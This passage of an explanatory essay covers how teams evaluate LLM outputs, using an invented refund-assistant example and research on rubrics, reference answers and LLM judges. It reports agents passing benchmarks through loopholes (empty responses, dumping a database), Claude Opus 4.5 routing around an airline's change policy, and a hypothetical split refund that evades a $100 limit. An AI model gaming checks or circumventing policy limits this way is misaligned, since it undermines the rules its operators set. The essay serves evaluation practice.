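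Nine practitioners who had built LLM products each used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. Nearly all worked on the task the researchers had set. In that task, a model listed up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and was told not to extract hashtags.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to pass outputs whose entities were mostly proper nouns. Another began to wonder whether to accept "Nike" as an entity when the tweet said "#Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Two others had opposite views on the same question, but EvalGen gave both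 of them code that just looked for the "#" character, which suited only one of them.

The participants rated how well the checks matched their grades on a scale of 1 to 7. Their ratings ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4. The researchers attributed the low ratings mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria.

In a separate test without participants, the researchers chose the criteria for EvalGen themselves and compared it with SPADE, a fully automatic tool. On product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%, while each set wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On summaries of medical calls, each caught only 33% of the bad outputs, though EvalGen needed fewer checks. Having people choose the criteria seems to help, but two tasks are too few to tell how much.

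Criteria drift means nobody can finish a rubric before reading outputs. A rubric's writer can only account for the cases she has thought of. Reading outputs reveals others, and a new model or prompt will produce more. Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria never fully settle, much as courts keep refining legal standards with each new case, but their study was too short to test this. The participants were also grading an unfamiliar task, and a manager who has applied the same returns policy for years would probably revise her criteria less.

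Some of these changes should worry a team preparing a release. If the manager relaxes "all" to "most" because the model often falls short, she has lowered the pass mark to fit the model she is testing. Adding a criterion against promising the money "today" doesn't raise this concern, because it makes her standard more complete.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) raise the same worry in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They asked ten experts (five dietitians and five maths teachers), ten lay users and five LLMs to write criteria for three requests in their field. Each did so after reading only the request, then revised or added to the criteria after seeing three model responses.

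The experts' first criteria drew on professional knowledge, such as a limit on the added sugar in a recommended cereal. Lay users cared more about layout and plain language, and the LLMs mostly restated the request. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether a reply was understandable until they saw the responses, and then they added an average of 4.2 each. One expert ruled out the paleo diet after a response recommended it. The LLMs tended to turn features of the responses into criteria and didn't add any for what was missing or wrong. After seeing the responses, all three groups wrote criteria that were more alike, often because the criteria described what the responses already contained.

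The researchers confirm that drift happens, but ask how much of it is overfitting, meaning that the criteria fit these particular responses too closely. They therefore advise having experts write criteria before seeing any outputs, then review outputs if the budget allows. They did not test whether this order leads to better scores. The LLMs in the study were 2024 models with minimal instructions, so current ones may well do better.

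The refund team can protect itself by keeping a dated list of its criteria, with a reason for every change. Before relaxing a criterion, it should ask whether the reason would still hold if the model had met the original version. It should also read some of model B's traces before comparing the two models. Criteria drawn only from model A's failures will favour model B, because they may not cover the ways model B fails.

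The refund team can check whether its grading standard has changed by using a method from *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025). The researchers had people rate the same control ideas in two waves, then subtracted each person's change on those ideas from that person's second-wave ratings of the AI's ideas. The team could keep 20 old responses and regrade them each time it grades new ones. If fewer of the old responses pass than before, the graders have become stricter, which probably explains part of any fall in the new scores.

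### Writing evaluations before or after the failures

Advice on when to write evaluations conflicts. Husain and Shankar generally advise against eval-driven development, or writing tests before building the feature. They argue that an LLM can fail in too many ways to foresee, so a team should write tests for errors it has found rather than ones it imagines. They make an exception for definite constraints, such as never mentioning competitors.

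Anthropic recommends eval-driven development. Two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about what the AI should do in an unusual case, and writing a test forces them to decide. Teams that wait too long to write tests have to infer what success means from a live system. Anthropic also writes tests for abilities that current models lack, to see quickly whether a new model has them.

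The two sides are closer in practice than this suggests. Anthropic tells teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and to keep reading transcripts to check that the graders are fair. Bolt, one of its examples, started building evaluations only after its coding agent was widely used, and had a working evaluation system within three months. Neither side compares teams that wrote evaluations early with teams that wrote them late, so both argue from experience.

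Anthropic is right about rules the team already knows. The shop could have decided whether the 30 days run from purchase or delivery before reading any responses, since an argument over a test case would have exposed the gap. Another advantage of early criteria is that no model's output has shaped them. But for problems the team doesn't know about yet, Husain and Shankar are right. In the invented example, the two written rules would have led the team to look for missed hand-overs and wrong policy terms, which make up 19 of the 31 first failures. The team wouldn't have noticed the other 12, and might have spent the time testing for imagined problems instead, such as the assistant inventing discount codes.

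The refund team should therefore write the date and hand-over checks now, and leave the rest of the rubric until someone has read the traces.

### Pass/fail or a scale

The team must also choose whether to grade each criterion pass/fail or on a scale such as 1 to 5. The hamel.dev guide favours pass/fail because it is faster and makes graders decide. On a scale, graders disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and often choose a middle score to avoid a hard decision. A team that wants to see gradual progress can split a criterion into smaller ones and report, for example, that a reply included four of the five expected facts. Scales also take more work to define. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) explains that the criteria must show what responses with the same score have in common and how they differ from responses with other scores, and that together the criteria must cover every response.

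The best argument for a scale is that failures differ in degree, which pass/fail doesn't record. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to pay the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Contrary to the guide, scales need larger samples to detect a difference only if graders use them inconsistently. If quality followed a bell curve and graders placed each response accurately, converting the scores to pass/fail at the middle of the scale would lose about a third of the information, so the team would need roughly 57% more responses to detect the same small change.

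Whether graders are that accurate depends on the task. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLMs score 150 items on three scales. They compared the students' average score with the models' average using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores match exactly. The correlation was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. But on the 0–5 scale it varied by task, from 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing to 0.517 for open-ended questions, which are more like a customer's message.

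Li and colleagues didn't test pass/fail ratings, so their results can't show whether the guide is right. But they cite earlier research in which people rated generated text more consistently on fine-grained scales than on coarse or binary ones, which is evidence against the guide's advice.

For a release decision, pass/fail still seems the better default, mainly because an average can hide serious failures. Suppose model A scores 4 on every response, while model B scores 5 on 90% of them and 1 on the rest. Model B has the higher average, 4.6, although one reply in ten is terrible. With a pass mark of 3, model A would pass every time and model B would fail 10% of the time. A scale is more useful for a quality that varies by degree, such as how clearly a reply explains a refusal, if the team describes each point on the scale and graders pass the two-expert test.

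### One decider or a panel

The hamel.dev guide recommends that most small and medium-sized companies appoint one domain expert, a "benevolent dictator", to decide what counts as good. One person can settle disputes quickly and apply a consistent standard. According to the guide, a company working in several fields or cultures may need more people, but if five experts have to judge a single interaction, the product may do too much.

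A product manager at Atlassian, a workplace software company, describes using this approach for AI features. She wrote concrete rules first, revised them as she read outputs, and was the final judge of quality. Her colleagues contributed test prompts and joined team-wide sessions to try to break the feature. Her account shows that the approach can work, but it adds little evidence that one decider is better than several, because she uses the guide's own phrase and had no comparison group.

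A single expert can be consistently wrong. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, experts and lay users noticed different things, and dietitians writing a rubric on their own might have given too little weight to whether patients could follow the advice. Some participants also left criteria broad on purpose, to mark points that people still needed to discuss, and one person tightening those criteria alone would skip that discussion.

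Having one person decide doesn't remove inconsistency. Using only one physician per case in HealthBench, for example, would have hidden how often the graders disagreed. Several practitioners who tried EvalGen changed their own earlier grades, and one twice failed an output they thought acceptable, just to match earlier grades.

The refund team could reasonably have several people read the responses but let one person make the final decisions. The returns manager owns the rubric because she knows the policy and is responsible for the money. The support agent separately grades some of the same responses because she hears from customers when a reply has confused them. Every few weeks, the manager regrades 20 responses without looking at her first verdicts. If she often contradicts herself on a criterion, it needs more work before anyone asks a model to apply it.

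## Scoring against reference answers and checkable outcomes

For some of the refund team's criteria, the returns manager can work out the right result before any model responds. If a $60 kettle arrived 12 days ago, the assistant should refund $60. She can write that down as a reference answer for a grader to compare with each response. The strictest comparison passes only responses identical to the reference. It is easy to run and repeatable, but it fails many good responses. Looser comparisons accept more ways of giving the right answer, but also more wrong answers.

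### Exact match and code checks

Exact match passes a response only if it is the same as the reference, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. This works when there are few possible answers. The refund assistant logs one of three decisions ("pay", "decline" or "hand over"), so exact match can grade the decision, though not the message to the customer.

Even numerical answers can be graded incorrectly. Anthropic found that CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research results, had marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…". Some of its tasks were also unclear, and others had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and gave Claude Opus 4.5 a less restrictive setup, the model's score rose from 42% to 95%. The rise reflects all of these changes, so it doesn't show how much the rounding problem alone had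 lowered the score.

A code check tests one property of a response instead of the whole text. For example, the hamel.dev guide describes checking whether a response in JSON, a standard data format, can be parsed, and whether a tool call has the right arguments. The guide recommends testing every condition in a check with at least one example that should pass and one that should fail. The refund team could use refunds of $100 and $101, and orders delivered 30 and 31 days ago. The two refunds will expose the mistake if an engineer has typed "at least $100" instead of "above $100".

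Code can also check that an agent called its tools in a set order. Anthropic generally advises against this, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers didn't expect. The refund team should probably still check the order where the policy requires one, such as confirming a customer's identity before paying her.

### Checks of the final state

An assistant can tell a customer that her refund is on its way when the payment has failed. A final-state check is based on the database rather than on what the assistant said. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) counts a task as solved if the conversation ends in a state equivalent to the one that a known correct series of tool calls produces.

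*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to test customer-service agents on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. An LLM plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if the return of the bottle is its only change to the database and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". It can look up records in any order and word its messages in any way that includes those amounts.

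This works only if each task has a single acceptable outcome. If the instructions didn't mention a payment method, for example, the simulated customer might choose a different one each time, and the final database would differ too. Yao and colleagues therefore ran a model on each draft task, read the conversation and reworded the instructions until they found no ambiguity. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks that the model rarely or never solved.

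A response can pass an outcome check and still be bad. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent might process a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks their policy. *A Matter of TASTE* adds that the check doesn't measure efficiency or the quality of the interaction.

An agent can also pass without doing anything. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks are impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. For these tasks the right outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns empty responses passes them all. That agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored about 35%.

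The refund team has the same problem with late returns. If 30 of its 100 test requests call for a refusal, an assistant that crashes and leaves the database unchanged will score 30%. The team can check for this by scoring an assistant that does nothing. For refusals, it can then require a logged decision and an explanation to the customer as well as an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues also recommend checking records that the task should not affect. For example, an assistant that pays the right refund but overwrites the customer's address should fail.

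### Word overlap and embedding similarity

The message to the customer leaves nothing in the database to check. Before LLM judges, researchers often scored such text by the words it shared with a reference. BLEU (2002), a measure for machine translation, is based on how many of the response's words and short phrases appear in the reference. ROUGE (2004), developed for summaries, mainly counts how much of the reference appears in the response. The F1 score combines both directions:

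F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the response's words that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that are in the response.

Another shop counts its 30-day return window from purchase, and its reference answer is "Returns are accepted within 30 days of purchase". One model replies, "Returns are accepted within 60 days of purchase". Seven of its eight words match, so precision and recall are both 7/8 and F1 is 0.875. Another model replies, "You have thirty days to send it back". Only "days" matches, so F1 is 1/8, or 0.125. The wrong reply scores seven times as high as the right one because F1 gives "30" no more weight than "of". BLEU also counts matching runs of two, three and four words, and on that measure the wrong reply scores 0.5 and the right one 0.

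Embedding similarity tries to compare meaning instead of words. A model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors **a** and **b**:

similarity = **a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Comparing embeddings gives more credit to the reply about sending it back, since "send it back" and "returns" have related meanings. But the sentences about 30 and 60 days also have very similar embeddings, as do "We can refund you" and "We can't refund you". A team would struggle to find a cut-off that separates right from wrong in such cases. Embeddings are more useful for grouping similar traces before someone reads them.

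### Lists of required facts

A list of required facts specifies what a response must tell the customer, but not how to word it. For the kettle that arrived 45 days ago, the required facts might be that the shop declines the refund, returns close 30 days after delivery, and this order is past the limit. Anthropic suggests similarly checking research agents' answers against a list of key facts that a good answer must include.

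Code can search for facts that have only a few possible wordings. For the other shop's two replies, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | "…within 60 days of purchase" (wrong) | "You have thirty days to send it back" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Fail | Fail |
| Word-overlap F1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| BLEU | 0.5 | 0 |
| Contains "30 days" | Fail | Fail |
| Contains "30 days" or "thirty days" | Fail | Pass |

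A phrase search can easily pass bad replies, such as "Returns are not accepted within 30 days" or one that mentions both 30 and 60 days. Zhu and colleagues found that a few τ-bench tasks (2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail ones) required text copied directly from the database, so an agent could pass them by printing the entire database. The refund team should also check for false statements, which usually takes a person or a model. If some facts matter more than others, the team needs to assign points to the facts on its list, which turns the list into a rubric.

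### An LLM judge with a reference

An LLM judge can recognise that "thirty days to send it back" agrees with the reference without a list of accepted phrases. The judge is given the customer's request, the reference and the response, and is asked whether the response is correct. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) compared three such judges with three graduate students on answers to general questions. On TriviaQA, the best judge's agreement with the students' majority vote reached a kappa of 0.93, which is close to perfect. The judges agreed less with the students on TruthfulQA, where a judge needs a deeper understanding of the question. The students also agreed less with each other there, with all three giving the same verdict on 82% to 86% of answers, compared with at least 93% on the other question sets.

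Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *VerifyBench*. They collected 1,000 reasoning problems with known answers and paired each with one correct and one incorrect response, which at least two people had checked. Guessing would be right half the time. Math-verify, a program that compares answers using fixed rules, was right 67% of the time. Its accuracy was 86% on numbers but only 52% on answers in words, which it wasn't designed for. The best LLM judge, gpt-oss-120b, was right 96% of the time, and the small Llama-3.2-3B only 61%.

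Yan and colleagues then removed the reference from the prompt, and most judges' accuracy fell by 5 to 19 percentage points. Qwen3-32B fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, so it made about five times as many errors. Without the reference, a judge has to solve the problem itself. The effect may be even larger for the refund assistant, because a judge can't work out the shop's return policy by reasoning.

A harder version of the benchmark has 1,000 responses on which five strong judges had split three to two. The best judges scored 88% and GPT-4o scored 73%. Because 709 of the responses are wrong, a grader that marked every response wrong would have scored 71%, almost as much as GPT-4o. A team should know what share of its test responses are bad before it relies on a judge's accuracy.

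When nobody has written a reference, a judge can answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 11 judge models on 21 tasks to see whether judges are better at grading other models' answers to questions they can answer themselves. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the link was weak. After controlling for whether the graded answer was right, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 combinations of judge and question set reported in detail. When judges used their own answers as references, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33.

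A higher correlation doesn't mean better grading, because one would expect it if the judge simply followed its own answer, right or wrong. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the method beat ordinary reasoning only for judges that could answer more than half of the questions. Lin and colleagues also warn that a judge with a wrong answer may fail a correct response for not matching it. The method could help a team that grades general knowledge or maths with a strong judge. For the shop's own rules, the judge's answer would be a guess, so the team would do better to supply the policy.

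### When the reference conflicts with the judge's knowledge

A reference answer helps only if the judge uses it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by taking questions from four existing sets and giving judges a wrong reference answer for each. In a random swap, the correct answer was replaced with another of the same type from the same set, such as one person's name for another's. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that seemed reasonable. For "Iceland is made up of a series of…", the reference changed from "volcanoes" to "glaciers".

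The researchers then wrote one sentence to match each reference and had 13 judges grade both sentences against both references. The right verdict depends only on whether the sentence matches the reference in the prompt. A judge that follows its instructions should pass "Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers" when the reference is "glaciers", even though it has learned otherwise.

Many judges did not follow the swapped reference answers. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% after random swaps and from 99.1% to 77.1% after plausible ones. After the random swaps, it passed only 14% of the sentences that matched the reference. On the other three question sets, plausible swaps lowered its accuracy by 8 to 13 points. Larger models in the same family were not reliably better. A version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering lost 14 points on SciQ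 after random swaps, while the ordinary version lost 49. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every set.

The conflict, rather than the task format, seems to be the cause. When Lee and colleagues swapped in a wrong answer that the judge had given, accuracy hardly changed. Judges' accuracy also fell less on facts that change quickly, which they have probably learned less firmly.

Changing the prompt helped only a little. Telling GPT-4o to base its verdict solely on the reference reduced the loss on SciQ from 49 to 34 points after random swaps, and from 22 to 20 after plausible ones. Asking it to reason step by step raised the random-swap loss to 66 points. The researchers read 50 cases where step-by-step reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge had used its own knowledge to override the reference.

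Random swaps can produce absurd references, such as an actor's name as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and a person might hesitate over those too. The plausible swaps are a better guide to what a product team will meet. The study also covered only factual questions, and a judge is unlikely to know one shop's policy well. The danger is greater when a rule departs from common practice. If most shops count from purchase but this one counts from delivery, a judge might pass a reply that counts from purchase.

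GPT-5's results suggest that the strongest current judges mostly follow the reference, but teams often choose a cheaper model because the judge has to grade thousands of responses. The refund team can run a small version of the experiment on its own judge by changing "30 days" to "45 days" in 20 references, writing one reply to match each version, and checking that the verdicts follow the reference.

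### Where references fail and how to repair them

A reference can be wrong even when the judge applies it perfectly. The simplest case is a reference that leaves out some of the good answers. If a toaster arrives broken and the shop's policy allows either a refund or a replacement, a reference that lists only the refund will fail good responses that offer a replacement. Zhu and colleagues recommend listing every end state that counts as success. The team could instead have the test customer ask for a refund, as Yao and colleagues would, but it should keep some tests in which the assistant has to find out what the customer wants. Yan and colleagues found that LLM judges often failed answers that listed the right values in a different order, so the judge's instructions should state when order doesn't matter.

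Reference answers can also become outdated. In OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser broke because websites had changed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. They advise testing in a frozen copy of the environment. The refund team also needs to freeze the date, because an order delivered 12 days before the team wrote the test will be too old to return a month later. If the shop extends its return period for Christmas, the team has to update every reference that depends on it, which is easier if a script computes them from the current policy and the order records. A judge that overrides outdated references is not a substitute for updating them, because it may override correct ones too.

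Scores can be misleading when the task or its reference answers contain mistakes. Anthropic describes tasks in a METR benchmark that told agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions failed while those that ignored the stated goal did better. Zhu and colleagues cite a check of 500 tasks from BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries, which found errors in about 12% of the reference queries. If every wrong reference caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect system would score about 88%.

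Anthropic recommends writing a sample solution for each task and confirming that it passes every grader. This shows that the task can be solved and that the graders work. If a strong model fails a task in all of many attempts, Anthropic first suspects a problem with the task rather than the model. For the refund team, the cause might be an order record with no delivery date. Reading the trace should show whether it is.

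### Answers better than the reference

A response is hardest to score when it differs from the reference because the model found something the reference's writer had missed. This happened when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A customer in distress wanted to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's policy forbids, and the benchmark's reference answer was to refuse. But the policy let customers change cabin and allowed flight changes in higher cabins, so the model proposed upgrading the customer first and then changing the flight. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls this solution "insightful (and legitimate)" and explains that the benchmark marked it as a failure because nobody had anticipated it.

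Anthropic is less enthusiastic in the model's system card, a technical report that accompanied the release, and describes the result as one "the policy was designed to prevent". The model had also found another route, which was to cancel the booking and make a new one. The customer was certainly better off than with a refusal, but whether the airline would also prefer this outcome depends on why it has the rule. If it wants to charge more for flexibility, a paid upgrade may suit it, but if it wants basic economy passengers to keep their flights, the response deserved to fail. Anthropic found that the model stopped using these loopholes once the policy stated that its purpose was to prevent changes by any route.

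Anthropic also made a corrected version of the airline tasks, which dealt with the loopholes and several other faults in the tasks and grading:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

The corrections also changed how the models compared. Opus 4.5 was level with Sonnet 4.5 on the original tasks but scored about ten points higher on the corrected ones. Sonnet 4.5's seven-point lead over Opus 4.1 disappeared. Anthropic advises against using the original airline section to compare models. However, it wrote the corrections itself, and its newest model at the time gained the most, so an outside check would be useful.

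The refund team could face the same question if model B receives a request for a $130 refund and makes two $65 payments, each below the $100 limit. The customer is happy, but the response fails because the reference is "hand over". The returns manager should read such failures and decide whether the reference or the response is wrong. Here she would probably keep the reference and reword the rule to cover the total refunded on an order. If she accepts an unexpected solution in another case, the team should add it to the list of good outcomes and regrade both models, because model A may have lost marks for the same solution.

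## Scoring against a rubric

A rubric lists the criteria for judging a response in advance. The grader checks each response against them, and a formula turns the verdicts into a score. This is useful when a response can't be judged by comparing it with a reference answer. For example, a reference answer can establish whether the assistant should refund the $60 kettle that arrived 45 days ago, but not how it should tell the customer, because many different refusals would be acceptable and the same refusal can be good in some ways and bad in others.

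### Kinds of rubric

Rubrics, and the names for them, come from education. With a holistic rubric, the grader reads one description of good work and gives one overall verdict. With an analytic rubric, the grader scores several criteria separately. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes atomic rubrics, in which every criterion is a yes/no question. Rubrics also differ in scope. A general rubric applies to every request, and a task-specific one applies to a single request.

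| | Shared by all requests | Written for the late kettle |
|---|---|---|
| One overall description | "A good reply follows the policy and leaves the customer knowing what will happen" | "A good reply declines the refund kindly and explains why" |
| Separate criteria | "Everything the reply says about returns matches the policy"; "The reply gives the next step" | "States that returns closed 30 days after delivery"; "Does not promise a refund" |

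A shared rubric takes less work, because the returns manager writes it once and can apply it to requests nobody has seen yet. But criteria written for one request can catch mistakes that shared ones miss. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna et al., 2026) graded the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results on 3,474 health questions, using physicians' criteria and GPT-4.1 as the judge. On accuracy and completeness, the summaries met 91% of the shared criteria but only 43% of the question-specific ones. A shared check for factual errors passed 93.4% of the summaries it applied to. But when physicians had also listed a specific wrong or harmful claim to avoid, 28% of the summaries that had passed the shared check made such a claim.

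A likely reason is that a specific criterion, like a reference answer, includes facts the judge would otherwise have to supply. The refund team can get much of the benefit without writing a rubric for every request. It could use most criteria for all requests and add a few for each type, such as late returns, damaged goods and refunds above $100.

### How HealthBench scores a response

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the best-known large example of a rubric with points. It has 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own criteria written by physicians. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, 262 physicians took part, and 34 "consensus" criteria recur across conversations. Agnoli and colleagues used questions with a total of 41,180 criteria and a median of 12 per question. About 30% of the criteria described something to avoid.

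Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Saying that antibiotics don't treat viral infections earns 7 points on one question, and recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one costs 8 on another. The grader decides only whether the response meets each criterion. Meeting a negative criterion means that the response did the bad thing. Then

score = (points of all the criteria met) / (sum of the positive points available)

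Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) give an example in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* from a test of their own company's medical assistant. A clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia whose bleeding won't stop and whose blood pressure is falling. A response gains 10 points for telling the user early on to call for emergency help and loses 10 for failing to do so. It gains 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. The assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and didn't say to call for help, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12.

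Two of these criteria describe the same omission, so calling for help is worth 20 points in practice. A response that gave the correct dose but didn't mention calling for help could score no more than 0.2. That seems right for an emergency, but a team that doesn't notice its criteria overlap will double a weight by accident.

HealthBench's final score is the average over conversations, so each conversation counts equally however many criteria it has. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official procedure as keeping negative scores for individual conversations and limiting only the average to between 0 and 1. Ravichandran and colleagues instead raise each negative score to 0 before averaging. The difference matters when some responses are very bad. If one response scores 1.0 and another scores −0.8, the official procedure gives 0.1 and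 Ravichandran and colleagues' method gives 0.5.

Adding up points also favours long responses, which have more chances to meet a positive criterion. The effect was weak among Google's summaries, where the correlation between length and score was 0.14. A later version, HealthBench Professional, adjusts each score for length before averaging, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

### Points and weights in the refund case

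Suppose the refund team writes four criteria for replies about late returns. A reply can earn up to 10 points, with 5 for stating the 30-day limit, 3 for giving the next step and 2 for acknowledging the customer's problem. It loses 8 points for promising a refund the policy doesn't allow.

A reply that meets all four criteria explains the limit, says what happens next and sympathizes about the kettle, but still promises the money. It scores (5 + 3 + 2 − 8) / 10 = 0.2. A curt reply that meets only the first two criteria scores (5 + 3) / 10 = 0.8. A third reply, which gives the next step and acknowledges the problem but never mentions the limit, scores (3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5.

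These rankings depend on the weights. The headings below list the points for the limit, the next step, the acknowledgement and the barred promise, in that order.

| Reply | 5, 3, 2, −8 | 5, 3, 2, −1 | 1, 5, 4, −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all four criteria | 0.2 | **0.9** | 0.2 |
| Limit and next step only | **0.8** | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Next step and acknowledgement only | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.9** |

Each reply ranks first under one set of weights. A manager worried about money might choose the first set, and a support agent who talks to confused customers all day might choose the last. Grading the replies more accurately won't settle whose choice is right.

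An average rubric score can hide serious failures, just as an average on a scale from 1 to 5 can, even if each failure carries a large penalty. Suppose model A always gives the curt reply and scores 0.8. Model B usually meets all three positive criteria and scores 1.0, but some of its replies also promise a barred refund and score 0.2. Model B has the higher average as long as fewer than a quarter of its replies make that promise. If 5% of them did, the penalty would have to exceed 40 points for model B's average to fall below model A's.

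Criteria that don't apply can also lower a score unfairly. If the kettle arrived 12 days ago, the assistant has no reason to mention the 30-day limit, and a perfect reply would score only 0.5. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source grading tool that lets the judge answer "cannot assess". The team can have the tool skip the criterion in that case, which removes its points from the total available and gives this reply 5 out of 5. However, a judge could also raise a score by answering "cannot assess" when a criterion is merely hard to assess. For the 30-day limit, the team can avoid this by having code check the order record to decide whether the criterion applies.

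The team can estimate the weights from overall marks instead of guessing them. Rao and Callison-Burch used a set of chemistry exams with teaching assistants' marks and verdicts on each criterion, but no weights. They used regression to find the weights that best predicted the marks. For three of the four questions, the weights explained at least 98.5% of the variation in marks. The returns manager could give 50 replies an overall mark, without adding up points, and the team could fit weights to her marks. A poor fit would suggest that she cares about something missing from the rubric, or that she treats some failures as unforgivable instead of subtracting points for them.

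### Edits that bring judges closer to people

A team can change how it presents its criteria to an LLM judge. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested several such changes on school essays and on responses to written instructions, using two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, as judges. It measured their agreement with human graders by Kendall's τ, which compares how two graders order pairs of responses. τ is 1 if they order every pair the same way and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.

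The clearest gain came from asking about each criterion in a separate call to the judge. On the instruction task, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.167 when it answered all the yes/no questions at once and 0.464 when it answered them one at a time. It had a strong bias towards answering "yes" when given all the questions together. Separate calls also helped in most of the essay comparisons, though by much less.

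Examples and background information helped in some cases. On essays, adding both to the separate calls raised GPT-4o's agreement on every criterion, including from 0.452 to 0.554 for word choice on one essay question. Adding them made little difference on the instruction task, perhaps because the example responses answered different questions from the ones the judge was grading. For Llama, adding both lowered agreement on three criteria for one essay question. On the chemistry exams, Rao and Callison-Burch found that five graded examples raised the accuracy of a newer judge, Gemini 3 Flash, from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 verdicts and making 32 correct ones wrong.

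Splitting an overall verdict into criteria did not reliably make judges agree more with people. Huynh and colleagues attribute this partly to complicated criteria and to ways of combining them that don't match how people form an overall view. They also found that judges mostly agreed better with people on responses where the people agreed with each other. Rewording a criterion for the judge won't fix it if staff disagree about it.

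The refund team should therefore grade each criterion in a separate call and include examples from similar requests, such as a refusal that passes and one that fails. It should test how these changes affect its own judge, because the same edit helped one of these models and hurt the other.

### Rubrics written by models

Writing criteria takes experts' time, so many teams ask a model to write them. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured what teams lose by doing this. They collected 1,147 pairs of responses in which people had preferred one, choosing difficult cases such as those where the worse response was longer or better formatted. Annotators wrote two to ten yes/no criteria for each request without seeing the responses. LLM judges then picked the better response in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the annotators' rubric.

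| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Seven judges were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own. Generating more rubrics didn't close the gap. When GPT-4o-mini used 32 of its own rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%.

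The model-written rubrics missed important criteria and added others that people hadn't thought necessary. Of five methods for generating rubrics, the best recovered 53.8% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched none of the human ones. In one case, a user asked for code that would convert every possible SQL database query to another system. The human rubric required the response to say that this was unrealistic and specify what it would cover. The model's rubric required particular software tools, so the judge passed a program that falsely claimed to handle everything and failed an honest response with a narrower scope.

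The gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that mislead judges. Some of the unmatched criteria may have been reasonable. But a model would also miss any criterion that depends on facts only the shop knows.

Good criteria did not make the judges reliable either. Some noted that a response failed an essential requirement and then chose it anyway because its explanation was better. Others counted how many criteria each response met, as if all the criteria mattered equally.

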